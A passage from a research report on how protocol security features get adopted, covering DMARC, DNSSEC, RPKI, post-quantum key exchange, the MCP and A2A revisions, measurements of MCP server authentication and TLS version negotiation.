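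Berezin attributes a jump in DMARC records to the bulk-sender rules but notes that many domain owners then went no further. The share of records with an enforcing policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in a month. EasyDMARC (2026), another vendor, reports that the number of enforcing domains is rising. The number can rise while the share falls if most new records use `p=none`, which requests no enforcement. Senders have widely adopted the records that mailbox providers required, but most have not turned on enforcement, which is optional.

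### DNSSEC

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, was first specified in 1997 and substantially revised in 2005. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the DNS root was first signed in 2010.

A domain's operator signs its records with a key. The registry above it, such as the one that runs .com, publishes a fingerprint of that key and signs the fingerprint with its own key. This chain continues up to the root. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check the signatures. Internet providers usually run these servers.

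APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts DNSSEC adoption in 2025 at 36% for validation and 7% for secure delegation. CircleID explains that the two figures reflect different people's choices. Validation is the share of users' queries handled by resolvers that check signatures, which is mainly up to internet providers. Secure delegation is the share of domains whose operators have set up signing.

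Neither resolver operators nor domain owners gain much by adopting DNSSEC first. A resolver that checks signatures can't detect forged answers for the 93% of domains that are unsigned. Signing a domain protects only visitors whose resolvers check signatures, and a mistake in the signatures makes the domain unreachable for those same visitors. HTTPS has also reduced the benefit of DNSSEC, because an attacker's server reached through a forged DNS answer normally has no valid certificate for the site the user wanted. APNIC (2025) found that some internet providers were turning validation off, and it described the case for validation as unclear to some of them.

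Setting up DNSSEC is also laborious. The domain's owner typically has to copy the key's fingerprint into a web form at the company that sold them the domain, and repeat this whenever the key changes. APNIC compares this to managing website certificates before automation. Several national registries, including those for .ch, .cz and .se, now collect the fingerprint automatically from the domain's own records. Registries for generic domains such as .com need approval to do this from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN's decision therefore affects the owners of 159.4 million .com domains, 42% of the world's total.

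No resolver could start by refusing unsigned domains, since its users would lose access to most of the internet. But slow adoption isn't inevitable. APNIC Labs cites reports that the share of signed names ranges from 0% to 60% across top-level domains. Since they all use the same technical standard, this variation suggests that registries and local sellers of domains have considerable influence over adoption.

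### Route origin validation

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Since 1989 they have used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. By default, a network accepts what its neighbours announce, so another network can claim addresses that aren't its own, either through a typing error or to intercept traffic.

RPKI, specified in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement of which network may announce them. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) calls this statement a Route Origin Authorization, or ROA. Other networks can check announcements against the published ROAs and reject any that conflict.

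Most address holders have now signed route origin authorizations (ROAs), but networks have been slower to check routes against them. Madory (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that ROAs covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time that year. By July 2026 they covered 67% of all routes, according to Hurricane Electric data in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. The same article cites measurements in which only 12.3% of networks had full protection from route validation and 36.2% did no checking.

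APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) attributes this gap to risk. Signing a ROA is easy and seldom causes trouble, but a network that rejects routes may cut off legitimate traffic. Checking also has limited benefit for a network that does it alone. Ling (2026) points out that such a network can still lose traffic to a hijacker if its upstream providers don't check, because they may accept the false route and send the traffic the wrong way.

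Address holders benefit sooner, because a few very large networks carry traffic for many others. If those networks reject a false route, it doesn't spread far. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* lists Deutsche Telekom, Bell Canada and, since February 2026, the global carrier Sparkle among the networks that do this. These networks reject routes that conflict with a ROA but accept routes that have no ROA, so they don't force anybody to sign.

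Networks can also sign their routes quickly. According to Kentik, China was the largest part of the internet without RPKI, and then its networks published ROAs for the vast majority of their routes within weeks. A few large carriers announce most of China's routes, so the change probably took only a handful of decisions.

### Post-quantum key exchange

When a browser opens a TLS connection, it and the server first agree on a secret key. A powerful enough quantum computer could recover that key from the messages they exchange. No such computer exists yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Post-quantum key exchange uses mathematics that researchers expect to withstand quantum computers. NIST published a standard for it, ML-KEM, in August 2024. Browsers combine ML-KEM with the older method, X25519, so that the connection stays safe from today's attackers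 even if ML-KEM has a flaw.

Both the browser and the server have to support the new method. If either doesn't, they are supposed to use the old one, and the user notices nothing.

**Some servers and firewalls broke because the new opening message was too long.** The browser's part of the key exchange grew from 32 bytes to 1,216, so its first message no longer fits in a single network packet. TLS has always allowed that message to span several packets, but this used to be rare. *Intent to Experiment* (Adrian, 2023) explains that some servers read from the network once and treat whatever has arrived as the whole message, even though the message begins with its length.

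Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, had been testing post-quantum methods together since 2018. According to Chromium, the project behind Chrome, a later trial was limited to certain domains, including those beginning with the letter "a", so that engineers could recognise related failures in bug reports. The trial exposed faults in Fortigate firewalls and possibly in equipment from Palo Alto Networks. Chrome's developers planned to switch the feature off by default in the next two versions. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would have introduced post-quantum key exchange five years earlier without these faults.

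Chrome finally turned on post-quantum key exchange by default for desktop computers in March 2024, but some connections still failed. Engineers at Versa Networks found that their firewall dropped the connection if parts of the browser's opening message arrived out of order. They advised customers to disable the feature in their browsers and released a fix in March 2025. In a mailing-list thread, *Compatibility of X25519Kyber768 ClientHello*, engineers traced a failure at PayPal's Chinese site to software designed to receive the whole message at once.

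Faulty servers are rare, but estimates vary with what is counted. Cloudflare measured them on its connections to *origins*, the servers where its customers keep their websites. In January 2025, *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* (Ahmad 2025) reported that 0.02% of origins consistently failed when the message was split and always worked when it wasn't. *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit) cites an earlier study in which about 0.34% failed when the post-quantum key came first. The higher figure probably includes servers with other bugs, such as disconnecting when they receive an unfamiliar key instead of requesting a different one.

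Cloudflare estimated in October 2025 that sending the new key first would break 0.05% of its connections to origins, which it considered too many. It listed the new method as available but sent the old key first, so a server that supported the new method had to request the new key, which added a round trip. Cloudflare now tests each origin daily and sends the new key first only where the tests succeed. It starts with a small share of traffic and reverts if too many connections need a second attempt.

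**Post-quantum protection spread quickly once the main browsers had switched it on.** Firefox and Chrome for Android followed in November 2024, and Apple's systems in the autumn of 2025. According to Cloudflare, the share of client traffic with this protection rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. By the end of April, Cloudflare (2026) put it at more than two-thirds of human traffic to its network. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data but includes bots, gives 57.3% of requests for the third quarter.

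Origin servers are much further behind, with only 12.8% supporting the new method in 2026, up from 0.5% in 2023. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts traffic and the other counts servers, but they cover the same feature and period. A few browser makers can update billions of devices, and Cloudflare can upgrade its side of all those connections itself, but each origin server's owner chooses when to update it.

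### What an attacker can leave out

Most of these features are optional, which limits how much they protect anyone. Suppose a fraction *q* of genuine messages are signed. If a recipient also accepts unsigned messages, a forger can send an unsigned one, and this works as well when *q* is 90% as when it is 10%. If the recipient refuses unsigned messages, it blocks the forgery but also loses the fraction 1 − *q* of genuine messages that are unsigned.

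Wider adoption therefore does little against forgery until recipients refuse unprotected messages, though it does make refusing them less disruptive. A resolver that refused domains without DNSSEC would currently cut its users off from about 93% of domains. Refusing pages without HTTPS would affect about 2% of page loads from public sites on Windows.

A recipient can do better if it knows which senders have committed to using the protection. It can then refuse unprotected messages from those senders and go on accepting them from everybody else. Several of the five features work this way:

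- In DNSSEC, the fingerprint at the registry shows that a domain signs its records. If the signatures are missing, a resolver that checks them treats the answer as false.
- In RPKI, a hijacker can't remove the address holder's ROA from the public database.
- In email, a `p=reject` policy asks recipients to refuse any message that fails the DMARC check.
- A website can use a mechanism called HSTS to make browsers insist on HTTPS on later visits, although the first visit usually remains exposed.

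The commitment must be stored where an attacker can't alter it. Signed Agent Cards need a similar commitment, because an attacker can delete the signature. If a separate, trustworthy record showed that a particular agent always signs its card, the client could reject an unsigned card for that agent, even while most other agents don't sign theirs.

Such a commitment covers only what its author has promised. In more than half of the DMARC records Berezin counted, the domain owner doesn't ask recipients to block all failing mail. A ROA names only the network where a route should start, so a hijacker can still invent a path that appears to start there. A newer RPKI record, ASPA, lists the providers a network uses, which exposes many false paths. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found ASPA records for about 0.5% of networks, and by July 2026 the figure was 2.54%.

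Post-quantum key exchange is useful even while it is optional, because the present danger comes from attackers who only record traffic and so can't remove the new method from the opening messages. Post-quantum signatures won't have this advantage. Ahmad and colleagues describe how an attacker with a quantum computer could intercept a connection to a server that has both old and new certificates, remove the new option and forge the old certificate. Cloudflare plans to stop accepting old certificates from origins that it knows support new ones, if their owners want strict protection. Proof of an agent's identity has the same weakness as these signatures, since an impostor can leave it out.

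### Testing the explanation

The starting years below are those of the first specification or public release, except for DNS, where 1987 is the date of the current core specification.

| Feature | Protocol from | Feature specified | Adoption, 2025–26 | Who had to change | Did first adopters gain alone? | Does anyone refuse the unprotected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 1991 | 1995 | 95–99% of Chrome page loads | Browsers and websites | Yes, once browsers supported it | Chrome asks the user first |
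| SPF, DKIM, DMARC | 1982 | 2006–2015 | DMARC at 46% of top million domains; enforced at 21% | Domain owners and mailbox providers | Partly | Large mailbox providers, for bulk mail |
| DNSSEC | 1987 | 1997, revised 2005 | 7% of domains signed; 36% of queries checked | Domain owners, registries and resolvers | Hardly | No |
| RPKI | 1989 | 2012 | 67% of routes signed; 12% of networks fully protected | Address holders and networks | Signers partly, checkers less | No; some reject conflicting routes |
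| Post-quantum key exchange | 1995, as SSL | 2024 | Over two-thirds of human traffic to Cloudflare; 13% of origins | Browsers and servers | Only if the other end had it too | Rarely |

DNSSEC fits the explanation best. It offers little to early adopters, nobody can practically refuse unsigned domains, and few domains have adopted it. HTTPS also fits, but its first twenty years show that a benefit to early adopters isn't enough if adoption is expensive or troublesome. In email, refusing noncompliant messages got senders to follow the rules, but the rules didn't require enforcement. RPKI is harder to place, since address holders have signed two-thirds of routes without anyone requiring it, probably because signing takes little money or effort and a growing number of large networks check for it.

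Post-quantum key exchange is an exception because it became the norm without any large browser refusing older connections. Its benefit to users is invisible and may be years away, so few users probably asked for it. It succeeded because a small number of companies could turn it on for everyone through routine updates, and because the fallback worked for almost all older systems.

The explanation could still hold if Google is treated as an early adopter that benefits alone, since it owns both a browser and some of the world's busiest websites. That is reasonable, but it changes the test to how many separate owners have to act before anyone gains, and how much work each has to do. This version also accounts for the slow progress at origins and China's sudden adoption of RPKI. It still fits the five well-known cases only loosely, and Google had a large role in three of them, so they are hardly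 independent evidence.

Browsers can quickly force out an older kind of signature by refusing to accept it when site owners have little to do. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use an algorithm called P-256 from 15 March 2027. Users who visit an affected site will see a full-page warning. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256, although US agencies had just warned of new discoveries affecting some cryptography in use.

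About a quarter of the web's certificates depend on such keys, and their owners have about fifteen weeks to replace them. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) gives three reasons why this is feasible. Browser makers can set a deadline and enforce it. Most certificates last only 90 days and renew automatically, so over 99% of the affected ones will expire before the deadline. All browsers already accept the alternatives, so users don't need new software.

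The system that US phone companies use to sign caller ID also relies on P-256. It has a governing authority and a regulator that could set a deadline, but only the first of Hurst's three conditions holds. A 2025 revision lets certificates use a stronger algorithm, but those certificates can't be used to sign calls in the format that every carrier must support. Before calls can be signed with the stronger algorithm, every carrier has to upgrade the systems that sign and check them. If someone learns to forge P-256 signatures before then, phones will show fraudulent calls as verified.

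## How MCP and A2A have changed so far

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers removed the exchange that had opened every MCP connection since the protocol's launch. They could make this breaking change, even though MCP's SDKs had hundreds of millions of downloads a month, because most software for the new revision also supports the old one. Unlike the phone carriers that sign US caller ID, MCP's users could therefore upgrade at different times. There is much less evidence on how many installed servers have upgraded.

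### MCP's five revisions

*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes MCP's original setting as a single AI application communicating with a server program on the same computer. The two kept a connection open and stored the terms set when it opened. Later revisions adapted the protocol to servers on the internet.

| Revision | Time since the last | Main additions | Removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
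| 2024-11-05 | – | Tools, data and prompts for a model | – |
| 2025-03-26 | 20 weeks | Login framework, tool labels, batching | First network transport |
| 2025-06-18 | 12 weeks | Questions to the user during a call, tokens limited to one server | Batching |
| 2025-11-25 | 23 weeks | Experimental tasks, new way to identify clients | Nothing major |
| 2026-07-28 | 35 weeks | Self-contained requests, formal process for extensions | Opening handshake, sessions, resumable replies, first design for tasks |

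The first breaking change came in March 2025, when MCP's maintainers replaced the transport, the set of rules for carrying messages over a network. Clients used separate addresses to send requests and receive replies with the original transport, HTTP+SSE, but use a single address with its successor, Streamable HTTP. The *MCP Protocol Upgrade Guide* for Hermes MCP, an independent MCP library, marks the switch as a breaking change and sets out a plan to support the new revision without dropping the old one.

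Some MCP features lasted for only one revision. In March 2025 the maintainers added batching, which let a client put several requests in one message, and they removed it twelve weeks later (Model Context Protocol, 2025, June changelog). In November 2025 they introduced tasks, an experimental feature for long-running work. Eight months later they moved tasks into an extension with different messages, so anyone who had built on the first design had to migrate.

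The July 2026 revision changed much more. Until then, a client began by sending an `initialize` message with its protocol version and capabilities. A server on the network could reply with a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. Those requests had to reach the machine that had issued the identifier, unless the operator set up a shared store of sessions for its machines. Now each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any of the operator's machines can answer it.

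Few people lost features they used. According to a summary by Arcade, an MCP vendor, of an interview with Caitie McCaffrey, a core maintainer at Microsoft, on Microsoft's servers 40–50% of protocol messages were overhead from opening sessions and listing tools, and roughly 90% of use cases did not need the features that sessions supported. Applications had also implemented sessions inconsistently, so a server that relied on them could work in one application and fail in another.

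The break made one safety feature, user confirmation, easier to offer. Under the old design, a server needed an open connection to ask the user a question during a call. Supabase, a database company, ran its server without sessions, so it could not easily ask. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Supabase's head of product welcomes that tools can now confirm with the user before they run a query that would delete data. The new revision also requires that servers question the user only while handling a request from that user's client, which earlier revisions only recommended.

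Another change could make destructive actions riskier. Under the old transport, if a client's connection broke, it could resume the reply where it had stopped, provided the server supported this. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the reply is now lost and the client has to send the request again under a new identifier. If the server had already made a payment when the connection broke, it may pay twice unless it recognises the repeat. This makes the label that marks whether a call is safe to repeat more important, but the label is still optional.

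### What migration asked of developers

A client and server cannot communicate if one supports only the new revision of MCP and the other supports only an older one. Priyadarshini (2026) concludes in *MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* that supporting both is the only way to migrate.

The maintainers did most of that work in the SDKs. They froze the specification on 21 May 2026, which gave SDK and client developers ten weeks to test it before release. New clients fall back to the old handshake when they connect to an older server. An upgraded server's behaviour depends on its programming language. According to Model Context Protocol, a server on the new Python SDK handles both revisions at one address. The test version for C# also turned on the new mode by default. In TypeScript and Go, HTTP servers keep using the old revision until their developers select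 the new one. Even an exact count of SDK upgrades would therefore not show how many servers had adopted the July revision or any safety feature that came with it.

Developers who wanted the new Python or TypeScript SDK also had to change some of their own code, because the maintainers had redesigned both libraries. A conversion program handles the routine changes in TypeScript. Developers could delay the switch, since the old TypeScript version will receive bug fixes and security updates for at least six months after the new one ships, and the old Python version still receives critical fixes. This makes the transition safer, but it also lets teams stay on an old revision for some time without any obvious penalty.

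GitHub (2026) supported the new revision five days before its release and told users of its MCP server that they didn't need to do anything. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that, to support the revision, GitHub removed a session database it had read on every request, stopped inspecting the body of each message, and reworked its login flow with a wrapper for older clients. The engineer who runs the server told Arcade that the migration was mostly deleting code.

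The change was harder for developers whose servers relied on session identifiers, as the maintainers acknowledged. For example, a server that kept a shopping basket in a session now has to return a basket identifier, which the model includes in each later call. Because this identifier passes through the model, the server should not treat it as proof of who is calling.

New projects had the easiest time. *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026) describes three pieces of MCP software that Willison built in release week, including a plugin that had taken about three earlier attempts. But Willison, GitHub and the vendors all chose to adopt the new revision early, so their experience probably makes migration look easier than it is. A small firm that paid a contractor to write an MCP server in 2025 may not know the revision exists.

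The MCP maintainers say in the release candidate announcement that breaking changes should not become the norm. A new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

### A2A up to version 1.0

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. The early versions changed basic names. At first, an agent handed over work with the method `tasks/send`. Version 0.2 replaced this with `message/send`, and version 1.0, released in March 2026, uses `SendMessage`. In July 2025, version 0.3 renamed the file in which an agent publishes its Agent Card from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json`, so a client that looked only for the old file would not find the agent. Version 1.0 also renamed the task states in messages, for example from `completed` to `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`.

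None of these changes is difficult to program, but each one breaks software that expects the old name. They are weak evidence about how easily A2A can change in the future, because developers conventionally expect that anything may change before version 1.0. Large companies have since built products on version 1.0, and A2A's maintainers have not yet tried to make a breaking change to it.

### Authentication as a late addition

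MCP's login rules are the best example so far of a safety feature added to an agent protocol after its release. The first revision had no authentication requirements for remote servers. The second, less than five months later, adopted OAuth 2.1 for logins over HTTP.

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves the access in a browser, and the program receives a short-lived code that it exchanges for an access token. MCP also required PKCE, which checks that the program exchanging the code is the one that started the login. This prevents a thief who intercepts the code from using it.

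The maintainers have tightened these rules in every revision since:

- **June 2025:** Clients had to specify which server a token was for, and servers had to check this. The aim was to stop a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another.
- **November 2025:** The preferred way for a client to identify itself became a document that it publishes on the web. Until then, MCP had recommended dynamic client registration, in which a program automatically signs itself up with a login server that has never encountered it.
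- **July 2026:** Clients had to check which login server a code came from, if the reply names one, and could no longer reuse one login server's credentials with another. The maintainers also deprecated dynamic registration.

The July check protects users only if the login server includes its name in the reply, which the specification recommends but does not require. The maintainers expect a future revision to make clients reject replies without a name, and they have asked that login servers start including it now. If clients rejected such replies today, they would lock users out of every service whose login server does not yet include its name.

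No MCP revision requires a server to have a login, and many have none. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each an `initialize` message and kept the 7,973 that replied as a live MCP server should. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

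| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure overstates the danger. But one server gave access to a company's customer database, which the owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The share of open servers that hold real data is still unknown.

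Zhou and colleagues then tested OAuth servers for flaws. They focused on the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They excluded duplicates, servers that failed or turned out not to need a login, and 316 behind strict corporate access controls. They found 325 flaws in the remaining 119 servers, each of which had at least one. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of these servers, and 85.7% had flaws related to clients that run on users' own machines and so cannot reliably keep a secret. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over an account.

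These 119 servers do not represent all MCP servers with OAuth. All of them supported dynamic registration, so the 96.6% figure does not cover servers without it. The corporate servers that the team could not reach may be better protected. The study also weights all servers equally, regardless of how many users they have. Still, every tested server had a flaw, which suggests that stricter rules had done little to make this group secure.

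**MCP's maintainers added authentication much earlier in the protocol's life than the designers of email or DNS did.** MCP has grown so quickly that most of the servers in the study were probably written after OAuth entered the specification in March 2025, so their developers could have used it from the start. Yet fourteen months later, servers without any login outnumbered those that used OAuth. Nobody had run a comparable survey before, so it's unclear whether the situation was improving. The results suggest that specifying a feature early isn't enough to get it adopted if servers work without it.

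### Abandoned, altered and non-conforming servers

Directories of MCP software make the installed base look larger than it is. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 17,630 listings from six directories over 14 days in 2025. More than half were placeholders, inactive copies, abandoned prototypes or otherwise of little value. The study analysed the other 8,401 projects, of which 8,060 were servers and 341 were clients. An abandoned server that nobody uses does not make a protocol harder to change, so the discarded listings are not in themselves evidence that MCP has become entrenched.

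Developers had updated 40.9% of the valid servers in the previous 90 days, while 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. The second figure is puzzling, because MCP was at most about 13 months old when the team gathered its data. Some of these projects may have existed before MCP, or the dates may be unreliable.

The study also found that 194 of the 341 clients (56.9%) used SSE, which lets a server send a stream of messages over one connection. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a move towards a common standard. But MCP had replaced its HTTP+SSE transport in March 2025, so many of these clients may have been slow to leave the old transport. The newer transport can also use SSE, so the figure doesn't show which one the clients used. In July 2026, sixteen months after replacing HTTP+SSE, the maintainers still gave its users another year to move, which is better evidence of slow migration.

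Other servers change often, without clients being able to tell. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. For the 8,900 with more than one published version, it compared each version's description, software packages and network addresses with those of the previous version. About half (51.1%) had changed at least one of these. In 40.6% of cases, the identifiers stayed the same while the content or destination behind them changed. The network addresses of 370 servers moved to a different host under the same registry name, and MCP does not notify clients that have already installed the server of the move.

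Most of these changes are probably harmless. A rewritten description counts as a silent change even if the developer only clarified it, and a company may move its server to a cheaper hosting provider. But an attacker could also use such a move to take over a server that people already trust. Kraishan couldn't measure the most important changes, those in what a tool does, because the registry does not record tool definitions. For example, `delete_files` might do something different in August from what it did when a user approved it in March.

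Kraishan also scanned source code for signs of security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding, but this link is hard to interpret. Only 56% of the scanner's findings were correct in a manually checked sample. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) checked alerts from other MCP scanners and found that fewer than half were correct. Large projects may also change more often and give a scanner more code to flag.

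The scan flagged unauthenticated network access in 9.57% of servers, compared with the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues measured. But many servers in the registry are packages that people run on their own machines, while Zhou and colleagues looked only at servers reachable over the internet.

**The official MCP SDKs don't enforce every rule in the specification.** *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.26.0 of the Python SDK and version 1.29.0 of the TypeScript SDK. The team's software compared the machine-readable part of the specification with each SDK's checks, and a language model then searched the code for violations of rules stated only in prose. The team confirmed 13 gaps in Python and 19 in TypeScript, and reproduced 27 of the 32 with test programs. For example, the specification limits one setting to values between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001.

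Both SDKs had passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite. The suite tests how running software responds from outside, so it can miss a rule that the code never enforces. Real servers have these gaps too. Sun and colleagues sent two malformed web addresses to 32 public servers whose owners had given permission, and all 32 accepted both.

Accepting a malformed address is a small fault, but a similar omission would be serious for a spending cap. If the SDK reads the cap as an ordinary number and never checks it, every server that relies on the SDK will have the same gap. Sun and colleagues tested the older SDK versions, so those built for the July revision may have fewer gaps or different ones.

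### How far the July revision has spread

No published measurement of the share of servers or clients using the July revision had been found by early December 2026. The last broad count, an April scan in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), found that 89.4% of 12,520 services reported the March 2025 revision and 0.7% reported the November 2025 one. However, the version a server reports can depend on the version the scanner requests.

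Many organisations have announced support for the new revision since July. The Agentic AI Foundation lists GitHub, Cloudflare, Amazon and others that supported it within days, and concludes that the ecosystem adopted it "almost immediately". By 21 September, Quarkus, a Java framework outside the official SDKs, had also implemented it. These announcements show that the largest providers can move quickly, but not how many of their customers have adopted the revision. Even Anthropic, which created MCP, was still introducing support across its Claude products on release day.

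Usage figures don't show how much MCP traffic uses the new revision. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, but it doesn't break the calls down by revision. The growth also began before the release, and OpenAI was expanding access to connected tools at the time. GitHub told Arcade that it had served over 100,000 requests on the new protocol, but without GitHub's total, we can't tell what share of its traffic that is.

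Counting the requests that use each revision should be easier from now on, because every request is labeled with its revision. A large hosting company could publish each revision's share without inspecting the contents of any call. Researchers will have to update their methods, because Zhou and colleagues found servers by sending the old `initialize` message, which would miss any server that supports only the new revision.

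The specifications are clearly still flexible. In under two years, MCP's maintainers replaced its transport, added logins and removed the opening handshake, and A2A's designers twice renamed the method for sending work. The case that installed servers lag behind is weaker because the most direct evidence predates the July revision, but the continuing support for old transports and the many servers without logins also suggest a lag. The specifications can change while servers lag because new software still supports the old revisions. This support has made it easy to introduce changes, but it has left open whether the maintainers could ever get everyone to stop using an old revision that lacks an important protection.

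The July revision also reduced costs for the companies that had to adopt it, which most safety features do not do. GitHub could delete a database, and other operators could add machines more easily. Checking spending caps gives a server's operator extra work and a new reason to turn customers away, while most of the benefit goes to the person whose money is at risk. Authentication is a closer precedent for such features than the removal of sessions, although a login also protects the server's owner, which a spending cap usually does not.

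## Version negotiation

Old MCP revisions stay in use because new software still supports them, so a client and a server must agree on which one to use. This exchange, called version negotiation, determines which protections apply to every later message. In TLS, version negotiation failed so badly that the protocol's designers had to replace the mechanism.

### The highest version both sides support

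In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the client first sent the number of the newest version it supported, and the server replied with the newest version they shared. TLS grew out of SSL 3.0, so TLS 1.0 is numbered 3.1, TLS 1.1 is 3.2 and TLS 1.2 is 3.3. If a client sent 3.3 to a server limited to TLS 1.0, the server replied with 3.1 and both used TLS 1.0. If the client and server had no version in common, the connection failed.

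The rule also covers versions that don't exist yet. A TLS 1.2 server that receives 3.8 should reply with 3.3. But servers rarely received a number higher than their own, so mistakes went unnoticed. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (Sullivan) reports that when browsers began to offer TLS 1.2, some TLS 1.0 servers closed the connection instead of replying with 3.1.

Browser makers could let those sites break, wait for their owners to repair them, or try again with an older version. TLS 1.2 had been out for a year and the servers were still faulty, so most chose to retry. After a failed connection, their browsers tried TLS 1.1, then TLS 1.0 and finally SSL 3.0.

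### Retries that an attacker could trigger

A browser can't tell whether a connection failed because the server is faulty or because someone on the network cut it. An attacker could therefore interrupt each attempt until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, even if both ends supported TLS 1.2. Falling back to an older version that lacks a protection is called a downgrade. The downgrade to SSL 3.0 seemed harmless while that version had no severe publicly known flaw. Then, in October 2014, Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals encrypted data sent over SSL 3.0. Few connections normally used SSL 3.0 by then, but because browsers would retry with it, most of the web was exposed.

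Downgrades also happened without an attacker. The slide deck *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance* describes how poor internet connections sometimes made browsers fall back to SSL 3.0. SSL 3.0 has no way for a browser to tell the server which website it wants, so users received the wrong site's certificate. Mozilla declined to change the fallback because it wanted to stay compatible with broken servers.

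After POODLE, browser makers switched off SSL 3.0, which affected very few sites. Engineers had also designed a marker called SCSV, which a browser adds when it retries with an older version. A server that supports a newer version closes the connection when it receives the marker, because the first attempt should have worked. SCSV works only if both the browser and the server support it, and many servers didn't. Firefox stopped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, once most owners of faulty servers had fixed them.

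Bitcoin's developers have since introduced a similar weakness. Bitcoin nodes can now encrypt their connections, and the standard encourages them to retry without encryption if the other node disconnects immediately. *Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* (2026) explains that an attacker on the network can trigger this unencrypted retry by injecting a single packet that resets the connection.

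### How TLS 1.3 passed for TLS 1.2

TLS 1.3 was supposed to use the version number 3.4. Its designers assumed that server owners had repaired version negotiation after POODLE, but in many scans more than 3% of servers still disconnected when they received 3.4. In one scan of a million popular sites, 1.63% failed. When the opening message carried TLS 1.2's number instead, the failure rate fell to 0.017%, so the new number caused nearly all the failures.

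Browser makers did not want to bring back the retries, so the designers stopped using the version number for negotiation. A TLS 1.3 client sends 3.3, as if TLS 1.2 were its newest version, and lists the versions it supports in an extension. An older server ignores the extension and replies with TLS 1.2, while a TLS 1.3 server chooses from the list. Lists were common elsewhere in TLS, and engineers regularly added entries to them, so servers had received unfamiliar entries more often than high version numbers. A list also allows greasing, which means regularly sending meaningless values. Thomson and Pauly say greasing doesn't work in the same way for a single highest number.

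This change solved the problem with servers but not with middleboxes. In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 for some users, and many more connections failed than with TLS 1.2:

| Test | TLS 1.2 connections that succeeded | TLS 1.3 connections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome to Gmail, early 2017 | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox to Cloudflare, early 2017 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
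| Chrome, after further disguise | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Firefox, after further disguise | 98.42% | 98.37% |

The draft had removed several fields that had been part of the protocol since SSL 3.0, and some middleboxes broke connections that lacked them. Engineers put these fields back as dummies and also made the server's reply look like TLS 1.2. The difference in success rates then almost disappeared. The current standard (Rescorla, 2026) still has a section on this "Middlebox Compatibility Mode".

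Lee and Kim (2021) found that TLS 1.3 reached 15% of websites 264 days after its approval, whereas TLS 1.2 took around five years. Making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 to network equipment made this possible, but Lee and Kim attribute the speed mainly to content delivery networks and other platforms that upgraded all their customers' sites at once.

### MCP's old rule and its new one

MCP's original rule resembles the one that failed in TLS. Under Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle*, the client's `initialize` message contains one version, which should be the newest the client supports. If the server supports that version, it MUST reply with it. Otherwise it replies with another version, preferably its newest, and the client should disconnect if it can't use that. The client isn't told what else the server supports. If an outdated client asks for the March 2025 revision, a server that supports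 both that and the November 2025 revision has to accept the older one.

The July 2026 revision removed this exchange. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility*, every request now includes a protocol version, and the server accepts or rejects each request individually. A server that doesn't support the version returns error −32022 with a list of those it does support. The client should then choose a version from the list and try again, or report the problem to the user. It can also get the list in advance by sending `server/discover`, which every server must support.

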